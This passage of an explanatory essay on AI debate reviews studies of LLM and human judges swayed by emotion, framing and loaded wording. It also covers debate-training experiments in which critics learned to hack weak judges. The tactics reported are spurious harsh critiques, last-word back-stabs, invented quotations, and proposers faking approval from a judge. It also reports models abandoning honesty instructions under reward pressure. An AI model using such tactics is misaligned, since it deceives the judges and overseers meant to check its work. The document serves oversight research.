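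In 67 per cent of these harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge reached the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. A referee who read the text could catch this. The two smaller judges more often invented evidence or stopped checking early, which is harder to spot from their text alone.

A newer judge may also name a cue and reject it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentions the claim that 90 per cent of people prefer the worse answer, then sets it aside because popularity doesn't measure accuracy. An audit of judges' stated reasons may therefore find some influences on some judges, but finding none is only weak evidence that nothing improper affected the verdict.

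### Point of view

A debater who is barred from telling the judge what to value can still choose whose side of the story to tell. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested how much the way a moral dispute is told changes a model's verdict. They used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways that were meant to preserve the conflict. Four others (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

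Surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, and verdicts changed about as often when the models judged an unchanged post again. Changes in point of view altered 24.3 per cent of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person altered 27.3 per cent, and a first-person version without the forum's slang altered 21.3 per cent.

Some of that instability may come from the judge's instructions, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva fitted to each style of narration. In their separate tests, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads first, changed 22.5 per cent of verdicts on the original posts. Models that reason at length were not much steadier, with 19.4 per cent of their verdicts changing across formats. The 24.3 per cent is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the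 effect of the narrator's viewpoint alone.

Open self-defence tended to backfire. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, since caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but all three blamed him when the closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all posts, such lines raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. A remark that the other person had "done this kind of thing before" worked better for the narrator. It states a fact and leaves the judge to draw the moral conclusion, much as a covert appeal does, although a pattern of bad behaviour can also be fair evidence about blame.

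### Emotion

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to short descriptions of actions. For example, the narrator of "Buying a purebred puppy" did so "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. On 4,678 situations where people disagree about the norm, the most sensitive model, Qwen-3-8B, rated actions 1.21 points higher with a positive emotion and 1.15 lower with a negative one.

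Saim and Jiang also used a set of claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differ by a few words. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary, but unreasonable to expect it after cheating on him. They added the same emotion to all four claims and checked whether the ranking reversed, with the unreasonable claims now scoring higher than the reasonable ones. With a negative emotion, this happened in 20 per cent of groups for Llama-3.1-8B and in 3 to 4 per cent for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. Larger models generally reversed less often, though GPT-OSS-20B still did so in 16 per cent of groups.

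Some of the shifts are defensible, because some of the sentences gave the emotion as the motive ("out of compassion"), and motives matter to many people's moral judgements. Remorse raised acceptability even though it is a negative emotion, and people often treat remorse the same way. Four human raters did not consistently give lower ratings when the emotion was negative, but they rated only 100 situations.

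These are moral questions, but the ban on value appeals makes most sense for factual ones. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested both kinds of question by telling nine models that experts or a majority favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the more accurate models were better at resisting misleading pressure. GPT-4o abandoned 6.4 per cent of its correct answers under the strongest pressure, while the average model abandoned 31.8 per cent. On moral questions, the more accurate models were no better at resisting, and models followed helpful and misleading pressure at almost the same rate.

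Kim and Flanigan treat this as a special weakness in moral judgement, but the models had matched the official answers to the moral questions only about half the time, no better than guessing between two options. If a model's answers are unrelated to the official ones, helpful and misleading pressure will look equally effective whatever the model does. The factual result is easier to trust, and it gives some reason to think a capable judge would resist covert appeals better on a factual question than the moral experiments suggest.

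### Appeals from the party under judgement

The experiments on stakes and expert notes mostly put the cue in the judge's instructions, which models learn to trust, whereas a debater can only put it in a speech. Brown and colleagues found that their false note had roughly half the effect when they inserted it partway through the agent's record. In a related test on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that named an expert but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler of equal length. This suggests that hints are weaker than claims, at least for hints about authority. Implied stakes might work differently, because the judge can supply the missing conclusion from its own values.

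*Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a debater's position by placing appeals inside wrong solutions to maths problems. Fourteen models scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The results discussed most fully cover four of these models on six sets of problems, or 24 combinations. A sentence asking the judge to recognise the writer's effort raised the average score in 23 combinations, while a plea for pity raised it in only 7. Where scores rose, the increases were small, averaging 2.3 per cent for the appeal to effort and 0.9 per cent for the plea for pity. The pleas for pity also admitted that the solution might have limitations, which could explain their weaker effect.

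Appeals to sympathy did not work more reliably on later models. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts stayed the same, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts became 0.39 points harsher on a 15-point scale, while Gemini 3 Flash's became 0.55 points more lenient. The statements also contained admissions and accounts of the event, so some harsher verdicts may have been a fair response to what the defendant said.

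The most recent results come from Lukassen and colleagues, who tested judges including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one test, the judge compared two correct answers to a maths or science question, one clearer than the other. An older model had rewritten one of them in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. For the five judges from 2026, the rewriting changed 29 to 38 more verdicts per 100 than repeating the same prompt did. Nearly all of these changes went against the emotional answer. When the clearer answer had the emotional tone, its share of verdicts fell by 55 to 77 percentage points.

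The judges may have had good reason to mark those answers down. One angry rewrite began by asking whether the writer had to spell it out, and the judges were told to choose the better answer, which can depend on more than truth. The 2026 judges were less affected than earlier ones by the order of the answers, but more affected by invented citations. Swapping the order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 21 for GPT-4o and 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding an invented citation to the better answer changed between 26 and 35, compared with 14 for GPT-4o and 7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

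A judge that penalizes emotional language would discourage openly moral speeches even without a ban. It would not discourage the speech about the 300 children and the council vote, because that speech contains no emotional words. Debaters trained with such a judge would have a reason to state their most affecting facts flatly.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new and much cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without written reasons. On 19 to 24 per cent of prompts, emotional tone, invented citations, claims about majority opinion or a swapped order moved the typical model's probability by more than 10 points without changing its verdict. If a debater's reward were that probability, training would reinforce whatever had moved it, and a referee would have no changed verdict or written reasons to examine.

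## Two training experiments in which critics learned emphatic language

In the experiments on human and automated judges, researchers chose which appeals to test, but debate training can produce appeals without anyone choosing them, because the reward reinforces whatever wins. Two research teams ran this kind of training on mathematics problems in 2026. In both experiments, critics learned to condemn solutions in strong language, although neither team was looking for appeals to feeling.

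### Harsh critiques in the Qwen experiment

One team trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on the harder problems in MATH, a widely used set of competition questions. In their format, called propose-critique-decide, the proposer gives a solution, the critic attacks it once, and the judge rules on it. In a longer version, the proposer replies and the critic speaks again before the verdict. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, which stayed fixed during training. The team also tried Qwen3-30B as a stronger judge.

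The debaters' rewards came only from the judge's verdicts, but the problems have known answers, so the team could check how accurate the proposer and the judge were at each stage. The proposer's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, it rose more under debate than under consultancy, but less than when the team rewarded the proposer directly for correct answers. With the Qwen judge, all the methods did about equally well.

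After about 50 training steps of the longer format, however, the Llama judge's verdicts matched the truth much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and less.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to attack every solution, right or wrong, in emotive terms. It would call a solution incomplete and declare that it "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". In the longer format, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then announce in capitals that it was incorrect once the proposer had no speech left. The team called the first habit the spurious-critique strategy and the second the back-stab.

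The complaint about proof standards resembles a loaded term. A contest answer can be right without a complete proof, so the critic has shifted the judge from judging whether the answer is correct to judging whether the work is good enough. The team thought the weak judge couldn't resist the emotive language. That is a reasonable reading of the transcripts, but they did not measure the effect of the wording, which would have required showing the judge the same objections in neutral language. They also suspected that the judge's instructions, which offered three possible verdicts, might have contributed.

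The proposer kept improving even while the judge rejected its correct work, because training rewarded each attempt relative to the others on the same problem. The proposer attempted each problem eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that problem. Suppose four of the eight attempts are right, and the judge accepts right ones 20 per cent of the time and wrong ones 5 per cent. The average acceptance rate is then 12.5 per cent, which is 7.5 points below the rate for right attempts and 7.5 points above the rate for wrong ones. The proposer still learns to be right as long as the judge, despite the critic's harshness, accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

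The team ran each method only once and put more work into the prompts for debate than for consultancy, so these results don't support a precise estimate of how much debate helps. The evidence for the spurious critiques is stronger, because they appeared with both judges.

### Two causes and two patches

The team attributed the spurious critiques to the game's rules. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, and nothing in the reward favoured honesty. The critic also spoke last in both versions, so the proposer could never answer its final speech.

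They suggested a fix for each cause. The critic could receive a large penalty when the proposer identifies a critique as spurious, and the two sides could make their final statements at the same time. Someone would have to decide whether the proposer's complaint is justified before applying the penalty, and the obvious candidate is the judge, whom the critic has already learned to fool. A referee could check the disputed step in a mathematics problem, but a critic that wins by mentioning 300 schoolchildren may have made no false claim for the proposer to expose.

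Simultaneous statements would end the advantage of speaking last, but a critic could still save its main attack for a final statement that nobody can answer. American policy debate, a competitive format in schools and universities, bans new arguments in the closing speeches. That rule would prohibit the back-stab, but it restricts only when an argument appears, so a critic could use loaded wording from the start without breaking it.

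The team didn't know whether such patches would eventually produce a robust format, or whether they would keep playing "whack-a-mole" as subtler failures appeared. Covert value appeals could plausibly be one of those subtler failures, since they can remain after a rule has stopped open ones.

### Debate with a word limit

The second experiment, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, was larger and more encouraging. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles, and the judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not update during training. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. The debater began slightly below that level and soon passed it. This imitates a future in which an older AI model supervises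 a more capable successor.

Each of the judge's eight votes was worth 0.125 to the side it favoured, and critics lost reward for exceeding their word limit. The limit covered only the part of the critique that the judge read, so critics could still reason at any length in private.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer before the same judge without a critic, and another with the true answers as its reward. The highest accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7 per cent with debate, 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent with true answers. Debate therefore recovered

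(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the truth.

The 45 per cent figure is uncertain because it divides one small difference by another. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95 per cent interval, 73.7 per cent, the same formula would give 23 per cent. The true-answer figure comes from only one run. Kenton and colleagues also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge understates the uncertainty in their statistics.

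They put more weight on what happened after the peak. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off and stayed up. Their emphasis seems right, because a designer who lacks true answers can't tell when to stop training.

In the runs without a critic, the proposer learned to write remarks into its solutions as if the judge or an opponent had already approved them. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such remarks when training was 30 per cent complete, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. In one wrong solution to a puzzle about a secretary's pile of letters, an imaginary critic found no flaws and an imaginary judge praised the logic, and the real judge accepted the answer. Over training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When there was a critic, the proposer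 did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

### Instructions that lost to the reward

The "Honest Broker" prompt that most of the critics received is a fair test of whether designers can prevent value appeals simply by telling debaters not to make them. It included instructions to put the truth first and to confirm a correct solution, and a warning that misleading the judge would be a direct failure of the critic's role.

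The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Kenton and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for the strongest possible evidence against the proposer, and the critics trained with it ended up behaving the same way. Both kinds of critic pointed out steps the proposer had skipped and quibbled over ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

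This happens because a critic can earn more reward by quibbling with a correct solution than by saying it is correct. If the critic says it is correct, the judge will usually accept the solution, and the critic's reward is near zero. A quibble that wins over one vote in eight earns 0.125, even though it seldom changes the majority verdict.

In separate runs by Kenton and colleagues, training also overrode an instruction telling the proposer to give convincing wrong answers. The proposer followed it at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with the normal prompt. But a critic instructed to mislead a weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, because the judge accepted them.

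So models seem to stop following an instruction during training when following it lowers their reward, whatever the instruction's moral content. If that holds more generally, debaters would keep following an instruction not to make value appeals only where such appeals don't raise their reward. The Qwen experiment fits this pattern, because its debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth and its critics became harsh anyway. The team did not test what difference the note made.

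The Qwen team found that the critic had no incentive to be honest. Kenton and colleagues tried two ways of rewarding honesty, using true answers to set the reward and keeping the proposer frozen. When they rewarded the critic for judging solutions correctly itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too noisy to learn from. Both methods also require true answers, and a designer who already has those has less need of a debate.

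### What the word limit controlled

Kenton and colleagues introduced the limit because, in early runs without it, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. They add in a post about the experiment that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. One likely reason is that a judge that rejects nearly everything gives right and wrong solutions almost the same score, which leaves the proposer little to learn from.

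Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept training stable. A word limit is harder to evade than a ban on moral language, because a critic can comply only by writing less. It also directly targets the weakness the critic was exploiting, the judge's preference for long critiques.

But even with a 150-word limit, critics still used bold type and emphatic phrases and sometimes dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy held. Kenton and colleagues describe critics who wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Like a loaded term, those words push the judge toward alarm before it has looked at the flaw.

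Critics behaved worst when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible reply to under fifty words. The critics then relied mostly on bluffs. They made up quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. In the published instructions, the judge is told to ignore persuasive language. It seems able to do this when it works through the mathematics, but if it can't check the solution, it has little besides the speeches to base its decision on.

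Adding a rebuttal from the proposer helped the weakened judge. The proposer became nearly as accurate as one trained with the stronger judge and no rebuttal, and the judge paid more attention to mathematical detail. But the proposer adopted the critic's habits in its rebuttals, including bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic. Kenton and colleagues admit they had hoped for different behaviours.

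The critics became more aggressive when the word limit was looser, so the experiment doesn't show a rule pushing debaters into a subtler tactic. If the limit had forced them to replace length with emphasis, the most emphatic critiques should have appeared at 50 words. Kenton and colleagues restricted length but not tone, so critics could use emphasis in every run. Whether a penalty on open appeals shifts debaters towards covert ones is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the penalty can detect.

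Three of the published critiques show what can fit within a length limit. The first is a good critique of a solution in which the proposer minimized an expression by assuming that a certain sum could reach its lower bound. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that an equation has only one real root at this bound, while the problem needs three. The judge checked the point and rejected the solution.

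In another debate, the critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error" in the proposer's correct solution. That phrase comes from the critic's instructions. Both prompts asked for such an error so that critics would leave out trivial objections, but this critic used the phrase to make a trivial objection sound decisive. The judge worked through the algebra and wasn't fooled.

The third critique comes closest to a covert appeal. The critic asked the judge to "carefully examine" the proposer's calculation of a derivative, which it called crucial to the argument. The calculation was correct, and the critic never said it was wrong. Instead, it used selective emphasis to make the judge suspicious of the calculation without making any claim that a referee could test. The alternative prompt recommended roughly this tactic for a critic that could find no error. The tactic failed because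 the proposer explained the calculation in a rebuttal and even the weakened judge accepted the explanation.

The harm from explanation lost to the limit is harder to measure than the limit's benefit, but Kenton and colleagues worry that the judge could miss subtle errors as a result. They also tried requiring a proposer without an opponent to set out its solution in numbered steps, each with a length limit, hoping to make the judge's task easier. The proposer's accuracy peaked lower than without the rule and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

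### Why the experiments disagree about judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate reduces judge hacking, but the judge in the Qwen experiment grew less accurate as debate training went on. The two set-ups differed in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

| | Qwen experiment | Gemini experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Harder MATH problems, which the debater had largely mastered | Contest problems with more room for improvement |
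| Judges | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B itself | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, at full strength or weakened |
| Limit on length | 768 tokens, or roughly 575 words | 50, 100 or 150 words for critiques and rebuttals |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer where there was a rebuttal |
| Judge's accuracy during training | Fell | Held up better than without a critic |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones. They think this is why the other team had to weaken it by limiting how much it could write while reasoning. A critic then has few real errors to find, so it can gain mainly by attacking correct work. In the Gemini experiment, the proposer made more mistakes, and the critic gained by learning to spot them.

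The effect of a critic also depends on how lenient the judge is without one. Kenton and colleagues measured judge hacking by the correlation between verdicts and true answers, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. This correlation fell less with a critic than without one. When a persuasive proposer argued alone, their judge accepted too many wrong solutions. A hostile critic pushes the judge towards rejecting solutions, which helps if the judge was too lenient but does harm if it was about right. The Qwen judge's verdicts were nearly perfect at the start, so a hostile critic could only make them worse.

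The word limit is probably the largest difference. Without it, the Gemini critics also overwhelmed their judge, as in the Qwen experiment. Having the last word explains less than the Qwen team's diagnosis suggests, since the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main runs without overwhelming the judge. It may still matter when the judge is weak, because adding a rebuttal helped in that case. But a rebuttal adds information as well as changing who speaks last, and either could explain the benefit.

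A third experiment complicates these results. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, tested a substitute for training that takes less compute, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its main debater on coding problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, the group generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, then used a weaker judge to score every combination. Selecting the speeches that the judge scored highest imitates what training would reinforce. If the best of ten random draws is selected, the top-scoring solution in a pool of 50 has a chance of 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, of being chosen, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw.

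On the coding problems, selecting for the judge's approval without a critic made solutions more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but it made almost no difference whether the critic gave its most damaging critique or just any critique. If that holds, a designer could leave the critic untrained, giving it no chance to learn emphatic language. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, debate against a frozen critic did no better than having no critic.

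Both findings are tentative. Arcadia Alignment used few questions and says its results don't settle whether optimising the critic is useful. Its method also selects speeches separately for each question, so it can't reveal habits that a model learns on some questions and carries over to others, such as the harsh critiques in the Qwen experiment.

One of the group's examples shows that a critique can persuade with a wrong number. A proposed formula gave the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a branching network. A vague critique left the proposer a 59 per cent chance of winning. A stronger one reduced that chance to zero with a counterexample, a centre with two branches each one step long, for which the formula gave 6 and the critic put the right answer at 4. The formula was wrong, but the right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one end and getting from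 there to the other end takes four steps on average. A definite figure was enough to persuade this judge, which had to answer in one word.

### What mathematics leaves out

These experiments show that training can produce unrequested emphatic language, even when the debaters' instructions discourage it. They can't show how well value appeals would work, because a judge is unlikely to have a moral preference between solutions to a logarithm problem. Calling a flaw in a proof "catastrophic" is loaded wording, but it doesn't appeal to the judge's sense of fairness or decency.

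In mathematics, the judge can also often check the work. The stronger Gemini judge rejected the bluff about logarithms by doing the algebra. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it substantially harder to tell sound arguments from plausible or flattering ones when the question has no objective answer. The speed-limit question falls in between, because it has a definite answer but a debater can leave out the figures the judge needs to compute it.

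Value appeals also differ from the Qwen critic's harshness in working better against some answers than others. A critic that calls every solution inadequate lowers the acceptance of right and wrong answers alike, which is why Qwen's proposer could keep improving. Suppose instead that a critic mentions that children walk along the road. The judge then accepts the true answer, that the lower limit failed to reach its target, 10 per cent of the time, and the false but welcome answer 15 per cent of the time. The wrong attempts score above average, so training pushes the proposer towards the welcome answer. A value appeal could therefore do more damage to the proposer than the Qwen critic's harshness, even if it changed fewer verdicts.

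This affects how far we can accept Kenton and colleagues' defence of a dishonest critic. They discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer, so they mostly don't mind what the critic does as long as the proposer ends up correct and aligned. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie. Their argument is reasonable for mathematics, where the proposer's measured accuracy held up. On a morally charged question, however, the critic's appeals could shape the answer they keep. The proposer and critic also share one model in their experiment, so some of the critic's habits may remain after they discard it, though they did not test this.

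Habits of persuasion may also carry over to new problems more easily than skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, the proposer's ability to win over the judge generalized better than its ability to solve problems. They suggest that this is because a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. They warn that a few exploitable questions could have an outsized effect on what a model learns. If value appeals behave in the same way, a small share of emotive questions could teach a model to use them even when most of the training set is dry. But value appeals might spread less easily than capital letters, because an appeal to children's safety, for example, does not fit a question about logarithms.

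The nearest evidence from a setting where values matter comes from *Moloch's Bargain*, in which El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. In the election setting, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. Such effects appeared even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful, which is consistent with the result for the Honest Broker prompt.

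An election differs from a debate about a fact because it has no correct answer, and voters may properly choose a candidate for their values. But the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric have different implications for a ban. The disinformation broke the instruction to be truthful. Populist rhetoric, which typically sets ordinary people against an elite, need not contain a false statement, so a model could use more of it and still comply.

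## Whether a referee can recognise an unstated moral appeal

If instructions don't keep value appeals out of debates, a referee has to find them. This is fairly easy when a debater tells the judge what a decent person would decide, and much harder when the debater only implies it. The closest test of the harder task is a linguistics study, *The Moralization Corpus*, in which Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected German passages containing moral vocabulary and compared how well people and language models could identify those that used it to press for something.

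### A value, a demand and a link

Becker and colleagues call a passage a moralization if it invokes a moral value, such as fairness or safety, as a reason for a demand. The demand, which may be explicit or implicit, is that someone act, refrain from acting or take a position.

One of Becker and colleagues' examples of an implicit demand is the remark that women still earn less than men, even though Germany's constitution guarantees equality. The remark contains two facts and no request, but readers will understand that women should get equal pay. In contrast, a passage that Becker and colleagues class as neutral describes researchers who collected data on child poverty and studied how politicians respond to it. "Child poverty" is a morally charged phrase, and a writer uses it in a different passage to attack a mayor, but the passage about the researchers contains no demand.

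The definition needs adjusting for debate, where a debater's side is known in advance and every speech therefore carries a demand to favour that side. A description that would be neutral in a history book can work as an appeal when a debater gives it. A referee who looked only for demands stated in the text would let through the speech about the 300 schoolchildren and the council vote.

### How the annotators worked

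To find candidate passages, Becker and colleagues built a dictionary of about 3,000 words that can signal morality, starting from 130 words such as "freedom" and "guilt". They searched seven kinds of text, including parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and court reports, for five-sentence passages containing at least one word from the dictionary. This gave them 11,503 German passages.

Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently judged whether each passage was a moralization, and an expert settled disagreements. Six trained annotators then marked the values, demands and people involved in each moralization, and a second annotator reviewed every file. Finally, three experts reread the test passages classed as neutral in the first round.

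The first two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of passages on which two people agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each annotator marks a fifth of the passages as moralizations, c is 0.68 and a kappa of 0.71 means they agree on about 91 per cent of passages. But when one marks a passage, the other marks it only about 77 per cent of the time. Two equally well-trained referees would therefore disagree about a fair number of penalties.

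They could also agree and both be wrong. On a second reading, the experts found 278 more moralizations, over a third of those in the final test set. These may partly reflect a broader understanding of the definition, but they suggest that a careful first reading misses a lot.

Overall, 47 per cent of the demands in the corpus were implicit. In parliamentary debates, where speakers address each other directly, 34 per cent were. These writers and speakers were free to say what they wanted, whereas a debater penalised for explicit demands would have a reason to leave more of them unstated.

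### People see fewer moralizations than models do

Becker and colleagues gave 150 of the test passages to three experts, two student assistants and five language models, all with the same detailed instructions. The students marked 23 to 24 per cent as moralizations, the experts averaged 38 per cent, and the models averaged 59 per cent. The team had marked 49 per cent when labelling the corpus with a slower procedure, so even the experts found fewer when working alone. The number of penalties in a debate would therefore depend heavily on who was refereeing.

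They tried each model on the full test set with seven prompts, from a minimal instruction to one based on the annotators' manual. They scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that are moralizations) and recall (the share of moralizations that the model flags). The figures below average the F1 scores for moralizations and for neutral passages, with 1 being a perfect score.

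| Model | Minimal prompt | Best of seven prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command A | 0.548 | 0.776 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.609 | 0.745 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.357 | 0.703 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.518 | 0.685 |
| Majority vote of all five | 0.538 | 0.762 |

A detailed definition helped the most. Adding examples or asking for an explanation did not help consistently. The best scores are slightly too high, because they come from picking the best prompt after seeing the results.

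Command A's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that, at its best, it caught about 79 per cent of moralizations and wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of neutral passages. Roughly 64 per cent of its flags were correct, and that share would be lower in a debate with fewer appeals. If 100 of 1,000 speeches contained a moral appeal, the same error rates would produce 79 correct flags and 180 mistaken ones, so about 70 per cent of penalties would go to debaters who had made no appeal.

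The published scores, however, are consistent with each other only if about 31 per cent of the test passages counted as moralizations, while the corpus's statistics give 45 per cent. Becker and colleagues may have scored the models against labels from before the second reading. If so, some passages counted as false alarms were correctly flagged, and the models' true error rates are uncertain.

### False alarms and misses

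The models flagged some passages that most of the human readers called neutral. These false positives were mainly passages that used moral vocabulary neutrally, passages that lacked the context needed to judge them, and borderline cases that a reasonable reader could decide either way.

One passage, from a history book, describes the politicians who "unleashed the dogs of war" in 1914 as breathtakingly reckless. The corpus labels it neutral because it makes no demand of the reader. But in a debate about who caused the war, the same wording would be loaded, and a referee might be right to flag it. The corpus therefore overstates how many flags on such passages would be mistakes in a debate.

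A false positive penalizes an honest debater. False positives would be hard to avoid on some subjects, because a debater can't discuss road injuries without mentioning injured people. If a referee penalized such words, debaters would learn to describe the evidence vaguely, and the judge would understand it less well.

Becker and colleagues examined 85 false negatives, moralizations that the models failed to flag. In 51 of them the models missed a demand, and 43 of those demands were implicit. Many of these passages described a bad state of affairs without calling for change, which is also how a covert appeal works. In a debate, a false negative means that the appeal reaches the judge and the debater isn't penalised.

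Across all models and prompts, there were 729 false positives and 85 false negatives on the 150 passages, which makes the models look too strict. But the 85 is probably too low, because the comparison treats the majority of the five human readers as correct. When most of those readers missed an implicit appeal, a model that also missed it received no error, and a model that caught it received a false positive.

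The dictionary search leaves a larger gap, because it admitted only passages containing at least one of the 3,000 words. Becker and colleagues therefore never tested appeals that contain none. A debater could say that a road is on the way to a primary school, or give an injured person's age, without using any obviously moral word. The study can't show how many such appeals a referee would catch, but there is reason to expect a smaller share than in the corpus, since the models seemed to rely on vocabulary.

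The results are more encouraging for open appeals. In 31 passages, at least 80 per cent of the human readers and at least 80 per cent of the model runs agreed that there was a moralization. Of these, 25 contained an explicit demand and 28 contained five or more moral words. The models could also state the demands in 73 moralizations well enough that annotators rated their versions 4.27 out of 5 on average, with no notable difference between explicit and implicit demands. A referee could therefore be asked to write out the demand before imposing a penalty, so that the debater has something specific to dispute.

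### Loaded language by technique

Research on propaganda allows a finer comparison, because its datasets label individual techniques. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, asked language models which of 14 techniques appeared in English news articles. Results for four generations of Google's Gemini show how much newer models improved (F1, where 1 is perfect):

| Technique | 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash |
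|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Name-calling | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Appeal to fear | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Oversimplification | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Bandwagon (everyone else agrees) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Newer models did better, but mostly on techniques that can be recognised from the choice of words. Gemini 2.5 improved little on 2.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were the newest models tested, and more recent ones may have improved further.

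The scores for loaded language are also less impressive than they look. The models only had to say whether a technique occurred somewhere in an article of several hundred words, whereas a referee has to identify the offending sentence. Loaded language was the most common technique, and if nine in ten articles contained it, a program that always answered yes would score 0.95.

Scores are much lower at that level. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) tested five models not trained for the task on sentences from Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian social media. F1 ranged from 0.33 to 0.50 for manipulative wording, a category that includes loaded language. No model exceeded 0.38 for the category that includes appeals to values and to fear. A small model trained on the Polish debates did better, scoring 0.61 for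 appeals to values and 0.59 for loaded language, but it scored only 0.29 for appeals to pity. The scores for values and pity are rough because the test contained just 19 appeals to values and 8 to pity.

Training a separate classifier for each technique seems to help. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.82 for six such classifiers, which covered loaded language and five other common techniques in English news. The datasets differ too much to compare this directly with the Slavic results, but a designer who mainly wanted to stop open appeals would have reason to build specialised detectors.

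The designer would also have to word the ban carefully. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people and four models rate bias in the language of news articles on a six-point scale, using one of three definitions. Switching from a definition about word choice to one about demeaning labels lowered people's average rating by about 0.8 points. The largest difference between definitions was 1.13 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.47 for GPT-4o. The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so it didn't show that a rating depended on the definition. People who had read the same definition also agreed poorly about individual articles, scoring 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Becker and colleagues' trained annotators agreed far better, although on a simpler yes-or-no question.

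### What the speech leaves out

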